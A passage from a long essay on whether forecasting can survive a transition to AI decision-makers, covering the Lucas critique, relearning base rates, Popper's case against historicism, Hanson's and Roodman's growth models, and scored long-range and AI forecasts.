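$$\text{output above trend} = b \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

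If $b = 0.5$ and everyone expects 2 percent inflation, output is 2 percent above trend in years when inflation reaches 6 percent. An economist who plots inflation against output over this period finds a reliable line and advises the government to keep inflation at 6 percent permanently. Once sellers expect 6 percent, the bracket is zero and the extra output disappears. The slope can also change. If general inflation becomes more erratic, $b$ falls because sellers attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond less to it.

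The range in the retaliation example rests on the assumption that people go on retaliating in 80 percent of cases. Lucas's argument is a reason to doubt this. People may retaliate less if they learn that the machines opposite them never back down, and more if they learn that the machines never strike back, so the true range could be wider than the table shows. Lucas was also describing how the same population responds to a change in policy, whereas the transition would replace much of the population.

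Economists have found little sign of the effect in practice. *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) examined every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's essay. It found virtually no evidence that substantiated the critique, and it used British data on the demand for money to show a relationship that contradicted it.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, offered an explanation. Estimates suggested that the US Federal Reserve had changed how it set interest rates during the preceding decades, yet simple models fitted to past data often looked stable across the changes. Rudebusch built an artificial economy in which people do look ahead, so that Lucas's argument holds by construction, and changed the central bank's rule by about as much as the real one had changed. A backward-looking model fitted to the resulting data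 showed "remarkable resiliency". The effect existed, but the policy shifts were too modest, and the economy's response to them too weak, for it to matter much. (Tests of this kind often assume that random shocks stay the same size, and they may miss real shifts when that is untrue.)

This is good evidence that human regularities can survive moderate changes in the rules. It is much weaker evidence about the transition, because Rudebusch's result depends on the size of the change. Replacing most decision-makers would probably be a much larger change than a central bank responding more firmly to inflation.

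Lucas's followers proposed to avoid the problem by estimating people's tastes and the available technology instead of relying on past behaviour. They reasoned that a model containing both could predict how people would respond to a policy nobody had tried. In *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Hurtado fitted a standard model of this type to one 20-year stretch of American data after another, from 1948 to 2011. Most of the supposedly fixed numbers drifted, including the share of capital in production and the willingness of workers to work more for higher pay. Hurtado described the drift as suggestive rather than a formal test, but concluded that a policymaker using this model in the 1970s would have gone wrong in much the same way as one using a Phillips curve. The remedy looks even weaker after a transition to non-human decision-makers, because they would change both tastes and technology.

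### Learning new base rates

Lucas did not object to short-term forecasting, though, and expected it to improve. Professional forecasters mostly ignored data from before 1947, kept re-estimating their equations, and shifted their predictions by the average of their recent errors. This made sense if $\theta$ drifts, because the latest data are then the best evidence of its present value. The drift is usually small over a few quarters but can add up to almost any amount over many years, so Lucas thought long-run simulations with the same models gave no information.

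Forecasters could do the same after a transition. They would watch the new agents, count what they do, and build new base rates, without needing to understand them. The difficulty is getting enough cases before the agents change again. To estimate a rate near 50 percent to within 10 percentage points, with the usual 95 percent confidence, takes about 96 independent cases. If $\lambda$ cases occur each year and the agents behave in the same way for $T$ years, relearning requires

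$$\lambda T \geq 96$$

A market with 1,000 independent trades a day would supply 96 cases in a little over two hours. A type of war that breaks out twice a year would take 48 years to supply as many. If developers replaced the agents once a year, forecasters of trades would have a good base rate for nearly the whole year, while forecasters of wars would see two cases and then have to start again. The war forecasters could enlarge their reference class by adding border incidents and trade disputes, but they would have to assume, with little evidence, that the agents treat these events much as they treat wars.

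The cases also have to be independent. If 10,000 trades come from copies of one program reacting to the same piece of news, and the correlation between any two trades is 0.5, together they provide about as much information as two independent trades. Learning how traders behave could then take a long time, even in a busy market.

Throwing away the old record at the first sign of change would be a mistake. Let the new rate be $p$. An estimate from $n$ new cases has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/n$, and someone who stays with the old rate of 0.8 has a squared error of $(p-0.8)^2$. The new estimate is the better one only if

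$$n > \frac{p(1-p)}{(p-0.8)^2}$$

If the machines retaliate 70 percent of the time, a forecaster needs more than 21 new cases to predict better than the old human base rate does. If they retaliate 30 percent of the time, a single new case is already slightly better than that base rate. A forecaster doesn't know the machines' retaliation rate in advance, so it is sensible to combine old and new evidence and give the new more weight as it accumulates.

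*Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (2023) addresses this problem for businesses whose demand data arrive continuously. Its method detects a sudden rise in forecast errors and then restarts the data used for estimation. The paper also cautions that using only data from after a break can give worse forecasts than ignoring the break, because its exact timing and size are unknown. Combining data from before and after the break can help.

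How quickly a method recovers depends on how it uses history. *SynForecast* (2026) tested this on 300 artificial monthly series of 144 observations each. Every series had a twin that was identical up to a chosen month and then jumped to a new level, by three times the typical standard deviation. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions:

- A simple rule that repeats the value from the same month a year earlier suffered only if the jump fell within the last year of data.
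- A smoothing method fitted to the whole history paid a small price for any jump six or more months back, and coped with a jump six months back far better than the others.
- A neural network that saw only the latest 18 months was almost unaffected by earlier jumps, but did badly if the jump fell inside its window.

All three methods recover because the series jumps once and then behaves as it did before, which is a mild kind of break. If the level jumped every few months, each method would usually be forecasting from data that mixed several different levels.

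Lucas suggested that when a government announces a rule and people understand it, economists may be able to forecast the response from how people responded to earlier rules, so they would need fewer new cases. They can't do this when the government acts without any pattern. Machines that follow published rules would be easier to forecast for the same reason, provided the rules actually govern what the machines do.

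### Popper on future knowledge

Relearning works only if the world stays stable for long enough between breaks. The philosopher Karl Popper had an argument that it won't. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets it out in the five steps Popper gave in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper starts from the claims that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history, that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism, his name for the attempt to find laws of historical development, fails. His main target was Karl Marx's prediction that capitalism would inevitably give way to socialism.

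The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Popper defended by saying that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Someone who predicted the content of a discovery in full would already have made it. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who reasoned from population trends and limited resources that mass starvation was coming, but could not have foreseen what people would learn about growing food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* says that Popper applied the point to every scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", so machine forecasters would face the same limit in predicting their own future results.

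Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law holds everywhere, while a trend describes a particular period of history and can reverse when the conditions behind it change. Base rates for human decisions are trends in this sense. Popper accepted that trends can be useful, but denied that they could support unconditional predictions.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step of Popper's argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things people will know later but don't know now, it follows that we don't know them now, but not that any such things exist. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they can't know the right answers to questions they don't know the answers to, which is true but doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The author thinks history probably holds plenty of surprises,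 but bases this on past experience rather than the logical proof Popper wanted.

A second objection in the same article, more useful to forecasters, is that people can know some things about the future without knowing everything about it. People in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one, just as an amateur can predict that Deep Blue will win without knowing how it will win. Popper conceded that his argument leaves room for some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

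Once we allow for these objections, Popper's argument gives us reason to expect surprises as often as discoveries are made. People have always made discoveries, so the argument also applies to the human world, where forecasters have still had some success. If superhuman researchers made discoveries much faster, the conditions behind any trend would tend to change sooner, and forecasters could not predict as many years ahead.

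### Physical regularities under intelligent control

Popper thought long-range prophecy was possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system. In *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, Ćirković and Walker (2021) argue that even the solar system may not stay that way. In 1945, astronomers could forecast the 1986 return of Halley's Comet with great confidence. The forecast for its next return, on 28 July 2061, rests on better instruments and theories, but Ćirković and Walker think it deserves slightly less confidence than the 1945 forecast did, because by then many more governments and companies will be able to knock the comet off course.

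From this they argue more generally that the universe will become less predictable over time, at least by human standards, because technology brings more and more of it within reach of intentional action, and things that intelligent agents can affect are less predictable than things they can't. They illustrate this with a deck of cards that someone turns over one at a time. If nobody shuffles, the order repeats and anyone can learn it. Prediction gets harder if someone shuffles after each pass through the deck, and harder still if someone shuffles after every card.

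Even in the last case, though, the chance of drawing the three of hearts is always one in 52, so a base rate works perfectly. The argument leaves out a worse case for statistics, in which somebody swaps cards in and out of the deck. Its second premise also isn't true in general. People who dam a river can make its flow steadier, and a thermostat makes a room's temperature easier to forecast. Whether intelligent control makes something less predictable depends on what the controller is trying to do. The argument does show that a regularity can depend on human inaction even when it doesn't concern human behaviour, because some forecasts that look like pure physics assume that nobody will interfere.

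### Measuring the horizon in computation

Martín Soto, an AI alignment researcher, has given a more general reason to expect prediction to get harder. To predict something is to reproduce or approximate the process that produces it, so prediction takes more work when the outcome depends on more calculation. Soto compares a rock with a block of computer chips of the same size. At the lowest level of physics, about as much is going on in both. Almost none of it affects anything we can see in the rock, so a crude rule such as "the rock will not move" works very well. The chips are harder to predict because engineers design them so that tiny events do make a difference, and their final state depends on a long chain of calculation.

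Soto imagines defining the singularity as the point at which the amount of computation per gram of matter on Earth passes some threshold. We might be able to predict certain large-scale facts up to two months ahead before that point, but only one minute ahead some time after it.

The density of computation sets only an upper limit on how unpredictable something is. A data centre that runs the same program every night does an enormous amount of calculation, yet produces the same output each time. Even when its output is hard to forecast, its electricity use may be easy to forecast. Soto grants that the result of a calculation may change only a few bits, which would barely affect many measures of forecast quality, but points out that people can easily make whatever we are measuring depend on those bits. For example, a single bit can determine whether a machine places an order or launches an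 attack.

Soto also questions whether the drop from two months to one minute matters. People who want to steer the future may care how many changes they can foresee rather than how many days. Forecasters could then measure time by the amount of thinking done by all minds on Earth, counted in computer operations. A forecaster who could see $X$ operations ahead before the singularity might still see $X$ operations ahead after it. The drop from two months to one minute would then reflect only the world's greater speed.

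Soto argues that the speed-up matters if the forecaster doesn't speed up too. A biological human would have far less time to think for each batch of $X$ operations. Someone who ran as software could think faster, but their share of all computation could still fall because the rest of the world would also be building many more thinking machines.

Forecasting could become harder even if the forecaster kept the same share of the world's computing power. Soto compared using $A$ operations to predict $X$ with using $10A$ to predict $10X$. If the larger world is ten separate copies of the smaller one, the forecaster can split the work into ten parts and do as well as before. But the parts may interact. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 100 agents form 4,950, or 110 times as many. A forecaster with ten times the computing power could study each agent as closely as before, but only about an eleventh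 of the pairs. The forecaster's own machinery would also benefit from richer connections, though perhaps by less. Soto thought past experience counted against this worry, and in many systems most pairs hardly matter. For example, physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following any collisions.

More computing also can't replace missing measurements. In some systems, such as the weather, small errors in the starting data grow until they make the forecast useless. If an error doubles every day, measurements ten times as accurate extend the forecast by only about 3.3 days, and a faster computer using the old measurements extends it very little. A forecaster would face a similar problem with agents who keep their plans secret. Soto also raises the possibility that our rules of thumb fit the kind of world that produced them. Developing new ones would take a great deal of computation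 on top of what it takes to apply them.

A forecaster whose computing power grew in proportion could probably keep up with a world that was only bigger and faster. It could still fall behind if the agents also became more interdependent or harder to observe.

Measuring the horizon in changes also affects how fast forecasters can relearn. If everything runs ten times as fast, there are ten times as many cases a year, but the agents also change ten times as often. The product $\lambda T$ stays the same, and forecasters get as many cases from each generation of agents as before. This does not hold for events that keep their old pace. Most places still have one harvest a year, so if the agents who trade and distribute food change every month instead of every ten years, forecasters go from ten harvests per generation to one harvest every twelve generations. Farmers also still have to choose a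 crop months before selling it, so a forecast that reached as many operations ahead as before but covered only a minute would not help them.

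## Earlier changes in what drives history

A few past changes were large enough to break a trend. Humans appeared, some of them took up farming, and much later their descendants built an industrial economy. We can test simple forecasting methods by applying them to the record before each change and comparing the forecasts with what happened next.

### Growth as a series of modes

The usual yardstick is world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took estimates of it reaching back two million years and asked whether a handful of steady growth rates could account for them. Something that grows at a steady rate doubles at fixed intervals, so Hanson added together several terms of this kind:

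$$Y(t) = \sum_i a_i\, 2^{t/D_i}$$

Here $D_i$ is the doubling time of one growth mode and $a_i$ sets its size. A new mode starts much smaller than the old one but eventually overtakes it because it doubles faster. Four modes fitted the 54 data points with an average error of 1.8 percent.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
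| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

Hanson suspected that the 58-year mode only smoothed the path from farming to industry. A second version therefore combined neighbouring modes $x$ and $y$ as $(x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$, where a large $a$ gives a sudden switch and an $a$ near zero a very slow one. Three modes were then enough, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. The estimate of $a$ was 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson attributed the difference to farmers and hunters competing for the same land, while industry and farming helped each other.

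The second version fitted slightly better, but it has since made a poor forecast. It put the midpoint of the shift to industry in 2020, which implies that the world economy should by then have been doubling about every 12.5 years. According to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, world product took from 2000 to 2019 to double. (Hanson's data include an allowance for better products that Roodman's leave out, but this explains only part of the gap.)

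### A forecaster in 1500

If a forecaster in 1500 had known how fast output had grown since farming became dominant, they could have extended that trend. The table compares the resulting forecast with Hanson's four-mode curve.

| Year | Forecast output (1500 = 1) | Output on Hanson's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| 1700 | 1.17 | 1.9 |
| 1800 | 1.27 | 3.8 |
| 1900 | 1.38 | 17.5 |

After a century, the forecast is 13 percent too low, an error most economists would accept. After four centuries, it is too low by a factor of nearly 13. In the twentieth century alone, output in Hanson's data grew 37-fold, whereas on the old trend it would have grown 8 percent. The yearly growth rate had risen from 0.08 percent to about 4.7 percent.

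Many other forecasts from 1500 would have held up. Eclipses came when astronomers expected them, and royal families kept fighting over who would inherit the throne. Industry gave people new powers, but people still made the decisions, so many patterns in human behavior continued.

DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, a set of course notes on economic history, describes the period from 5000 BC to AD 1500 as one in which better technology led to more people and not to better lives. That pattern later ended. Someone in 1500 who learned that output was about to soar would sensibly have predicted a crowded world that was as poor as ever, but incomes rose and families eventually shrank. Roodman cites figures of 4.97 births per woman worldwide in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Even a perfect forecast of output would therefore have led to a bad forecast of how people lived.

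The shift to farming upset forecasts less, at least at first. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* notes that while the people of Abu Hureyra, an early farming village, were growing cereals, almost everyone else was still gathering plants and hunting. A forager who predicted that most people would still live by foraging a thousand years later would have been right.

### Forecasting the next mode

Hanson assumed that the next jump in speed would resemble the earlier ones. If we count the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, as the mode before hunting, then each mode in the three-mode version doubled roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives a world economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The four-mode version gives a doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years.

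*Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), an email announcing the work, forecast that the next doubling time would be between one month and four years. The abstract of the final version, finished in 2000, described it as "measured in days, not years". By 2008, Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, gave a range of a week to a month. These differences come largely from the choice of formula, and the formulas fit the data almost equally well.

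The date of the next shift is even harder to predict. If each mode lasts for about as many doublings of output as an earlier one did, the four-mode version implies that the next shift could come in 2032, 2066 or 2162. It also gave 1963, and the three-mode version gave 1976 and 1996, all of which had passed when Hanson wrote.

In 1700, this rule would have predicted a new doubling time of three to six years, based on the jumps to hunting and to farming and on farming's doubling time of 860 years. The real figure was about 15 years, so the prediction would have been wrong by a factor of between 2.5 and 5. Extending the farming trend would have been wrong by a factor of almost 60. The rule would have put the date of the change far too late, because hunting lasted for 8.7 doublings of output and farming would not have reached that number until about 2780. This is not an independent test, since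 Hanson chose the rule after seeing how industry turned out.

Hanson tested his model using only data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the three-mode version predicted 22-fold. Actual growth was 37-fold. But industry was well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the model can follow a shift that has begun, not that anyone could have predicted the shift beforehand.

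Hanson suggested that if a new growth mode starts small, an early sign would be some part of the economy already growing at the new rate. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, when world product took about a century to double. An observer in 1800 could have noticed this. But fast-growing sectors are common and, as Hanson acknowledged, almost all of them slow down as they run into the limits of the wider economy.

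The small number of cases limits any forecast of this kind. The 2008 range of a week to a month comes from two jumps, one of about 60-fold and one of about 250-fold. If the next jump is a random draw from the same distribution, it is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, so it has only a one-in-three chance of falling between the first two. Even someone who accepts all of Hanson's assumptions should therefore expect the next doubling time to fall outside the range.

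Hanson was also unsure that the series would continue. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if it didn't. A reply in the comments, evidently Hanson's, gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half.

### One accelerating curve

Other researchers see a single curve that keeps getting steeper, with no separate modes. In their basic equation, growth depends on the size $y$ that the economy or population has already reached:

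$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{B}$$

If $B$ is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth at the rate $s$. If $B$ is positive, a bigger economy grows faster. Economists have a plausible reason to expect this, because more people come up with more ideas, and any number of people can use the same idea at once. The solution is a hyperbola,

$$y = \left[sB\,(t_c - t)\right]^{-1/B}$$

which becomes infinite at the date $t_c$.

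It's easiest to see why by following the doublings. Each time $y$ doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of $2^B$, so the next doubling takes only $2^{-B}$ times as long. Roodman's preferred estimate of $B$ is 0.55, which makes each doubling take 68 percent as long as the last. If the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, the next takes 13, the one after that about 9, and so on. There are infinitely many doublings still to come, but together they take only

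$$19 \times \frac{0.68}{1-0.68} \approx 41 \text{ years}$$

and the economy becomes infinite in about 2060.

No real economy can grow to infinite size, so the equation has to stop describing the world at some point before $t_c$. Nothing dramatic need happen on that date. Roodman notes that the equation leaves out the time new inventions take to spread, changes in how much people invest as conditions change, and the limited flow of usable energy the Earth receives. When Roodman added a stock of natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then crashed to zero. The same history is therefore compatible with both a boom that levels off and a collapse, and the fitted infinity doesn't show which to expect.

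The best-known of these dates, 13 November 2026, has just passed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it became infinite in 2026, though they picked the exact day as a joke. The growth rate of population peaked in 1968 and then fell by half, according to an article from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola for world product became infinite in 2004. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) puts the date at 2052, give or take ten years.

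Roodman's version adds random shocks, so it produces a range of possible histories. Fitted to data since 10,000 BC, it gives a median date of 2047 for the explosion and a negligible chance that it never happens. Most of the historical figures fall close to the middle of the predicted range, but the model was fitted to those same figures. In a harder test, Roodman forecast each date using only earlier data. Growth was well above the forecasts during the first century of the industrial revolution and has been below them since 1960. With data only up to 2000, the median date for the explosion was 2031, so 19 more years of data made it 16 years later.

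Roodman's test suggests that history did not accelerate along one smooth curve that a forecaster could have extended through the industrial revolution without noticing a break. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* similarly finds that population first grew exponentially and entered its hyperbolic phase only around 1700. Hanson's modes fit the record much more closely than a hyperbola does, with an average error of 1.8 percent compared with 10 percent, but they have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three.

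Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity grows by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Forecasters who extended a straight line would have done well between those dates, but they would still have needed to know when the next increase was coming.

### Weak data and the case against acceleration

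All these curves depend on guesses about the distant past. Roodman uses an error range of 25 percent either way for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. The sources aren't independent, because historians have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two serious attempts to estimate world economic growth over the long run. One of them estimated early incomes from population figures, so its output figures for most of history largely reflect population.

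The hunting mode has the weakest support. Hanson based it on estimates of ten thousand people about two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman points out that the first comes from genetic evidence and covers only the breeding population from which people today descend. The second appears to be an arithmetic error, because the area and density in its source multiply to 9.65 million. That is more than the roughly 4 million people alive when farming began, so using the corrected figure would leave no steady growth to fit. The single curve is less sensitive to errors in the data. When Roodman shifted all the old figures up or down by their full margin of error, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050.

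In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which is mainly an argument against Good's intelligence explosion, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that growth has sometimes accelerated but denies that this is a reason to expect further acceleration. His example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Anyone who projected this hyperbolic growth forward made what he calls a "Malthusian mistake". Fast growth often slows, so anyone forecasting sustained acceleration needs a reason to think growth won't slow this time.

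Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, between 1971 and 2014 only by putting far more money and people into research. By 2014, each unit of research achieved an eighteenth of what it had in 1971.

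This is strong evidence that progress takes more and more resources, but growth can still speed up if the resources for research grow fast enough to make up for this. In Roodman's model they do, because a larger economy spends more on research. Thorstad's examples also come from research led by people, who take decades to raise and train. After the transition, the supply of researchers might no longer grow so slowly, though the returns to research might well keep falling, since that seems to come from the problems themselves.

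### Are these the right cases?

Hanson's forecast uses what psychologists call the outside view, forecasting from a reference class alone. This often works well. People are usually too optimistic about when they will finish their Christmas shopping, and they would do better to recall when they finished last year. *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008) treats the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry as the reference class for the next big change. Hanson predicted that people would make excuses for treating the next one as an exception, as they had for the dotcom economy.

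Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, replied with the Lucas critique, pointing out that human thought had produced all the recent trends. He had once asked Ray Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law continued at the same pace past the point where computers had a billion times the power of a brain. If the engineers ran on computers and thought a million times faster than people do, they could fit all the thinking time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing into about 21 hours, so it would be odd if they still took 18 months to double the speed of a chip.

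A commenter on *The Weak Inside View* replied that engineers were already using more and more computing power to design each generation of chips, yet the pace had stayed the same because the problems kept getting harder. Yudkowsky thought it would be a strange coincidence if the difficulty rose at exactly the rate needed to cancel out much faster minds, but neither of them could cite data on such minds.

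Yudkowsky also complained that people who take the outside view can't agree on the reference class, a problem that *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) calls "reference class tennis". Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose the growth modes, and another writer chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. In Yudkowsky's view, the outside view works for Christmas shopping because this year's is much like last year's, but it should work less well for something that differs from all the past cases more than they differ from one another.

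Hanson argued that inventing theories about a world nobody has seen is far too easy, so forecasters should rely on concepts that have already proved useful where they could be checked. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2010 essay, he added that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that he had offered many arguments besides the projection from past jumps. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the differences between the cases remain.

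Most earlier shifts in what drives history offer no precedent for a change in the kind of mind that makes decisions. Humans with essentially the same brains produced both farming and industry. Among the shifts with any output figures, only the arrival of humans put a new kind of mind in charge, and it has the poorest data. It still shows how badly extrapolating a trend can fail in such a case. Animal brains had been doubling in size every 34 million years, and nobody could have used that rate to foresee a species that would double its numbers in a few decades.

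Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that growth would probably speed up, but disagreed over whether past jumps could be used to predict by how much. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's figures were too precise and probably too low, because Hanson imagined an economy that ran on copies of human minds and left out better-designed ones.

There is no record of forecasts made before farming, and few people foresaw industry. Malthus is the closest example we have of a forecaster whose predictions failed because of one of these shifts. His rule that population tends to outrun the food supply had described the previous several thousand years quite well, and in 1798 he had little reason to think it was about to fail. People who forecast the transition today have an advantage, because they know which change they are worried about and can decide beforehand which trends to stop trusting. No forecaster had that advantage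 in the earlier shifts, so nobody knows how much it helps.

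## How scored forecasts have fared over decades and on AI

If people can't predict human politics ten years ahead, they have no skill at that range to lose when machines take over. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began measuring forecasting skill in the 1980s, mostly with forecasts one to five years ahead. Specialists had trouble beating the base rate on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. On those subjects, most of forecasters' skill comes from the base rate, which is a pattern in human affairs.

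### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Tetlock also collected much longer-range forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last deadline passed in 2022. In 1988, 13 people, including four specialists in nuclear weapons, estimated how likely each of 21 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, a group of 34 answered the same question about a similar list and also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. They spent about a minute on each country.

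The table gives their Brier scores. The baseline always forecasts the true frequency of change over that period, which nobody could have known beforehand. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from rounded scores.

| Subject | Years ahead | Baseline | Non-experts | Experts | Experts' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
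| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

Even 25 years ahead, the nuclear specialists' forecasts had about half the baseline's error. On average they gave a 72 percent probability to the cases that did go nuclear and 9 percent to the rest. Five years ahead there was almost nothing to predict, because only Pakistan's 1998 tests counted. Expertise made no difference to the border forecasts, which had lost most of their advantage over the baseline at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated the curves and found that border forecasts would become no better than a flat 50 percent after just over 50 years. They would probably stop beating the tougher baseline in the table not long after 25 years.

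These results are close to a best case, because Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The samples were also tiny, with India, Pakistan and North Korea accounting for every nuclear declaration.

The specialists' advantage may have come from a few simple questions: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether its government fears for its survival, whether allies could reassure it, and whether sanctions or aid could change its mind. The first question is partly about physics, because a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium no matter who builds it. The others are about how human governments respond to fear and pressure, and forecasters would have to learn the answers again for machines.

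The nuclear specialists were also better at adding up risk over time. If an event has a constant chance $f$ in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ periods is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

so a risk of 1 percent a year becomes 63 percent over a century. This only works while $f$ stays the same, which a transition might well prevent.

Tetlock and colleagues also calculated how a great shock would have changed the scores. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of somebody using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the other respondents put it at 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had used one before 2007, the specialists' Brier score for their 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. A forecaster who is more confident that the usual pattern will continue gets a worse score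 when it stops, however good their record was until then.

Older long-range forecasts add little to this. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviews past forecasting exercises. Its main finding, quoted in *How feasible is long range forecasting*, is that it is difficult to learn much of value from them. Many of the forecasts are too vague to score, the data needed to check them may be hard to find, and forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Some were precise enough to score, such as a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But population is unusually easy to forecast over 20 years, because most of the people who will be alive at the end have already been born.

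### The 2022 tournament

With AI, forecasters have for the first time used methods based on human history to predict how quickly a non-human kind of mind will improve. But until very recently, people did nearly all the research, raised the money and ordered the chips. The scores therefore measure how well people foresaw AI's arrival and are only indirect evidence about forecasting in a world that AI runs.

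The largest set of scores comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how the tournament brought together experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The institute reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022, and that 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers by mid-2025.

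Four of the questions were about AI's results on benchmarks (standard tests) and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
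| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

How bad this is depends on how closely the four results were linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures imply about 1 in 500. If one underlying cause drove them all, the chance could be as high as that of the olympiad result alone, which was 1 in 43 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 12 by the experts'.

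The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it was. So forecasters can make large errors about other technologies as well as AI, and the errors don't always go in the same direction.

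Across all the questions, individual superforecasters and experts did worse than two mechanical rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

### More misses on AI

The misses continued after the tournament. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with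 the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The 5 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, whereas a 50 percent forecast would have scored 0.25.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, collected similar cases in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He included his own forecasts, which were more optimistic than most.

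| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will solve a problem like the Millennium ones | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd, August 2025) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd, August 2025) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
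| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

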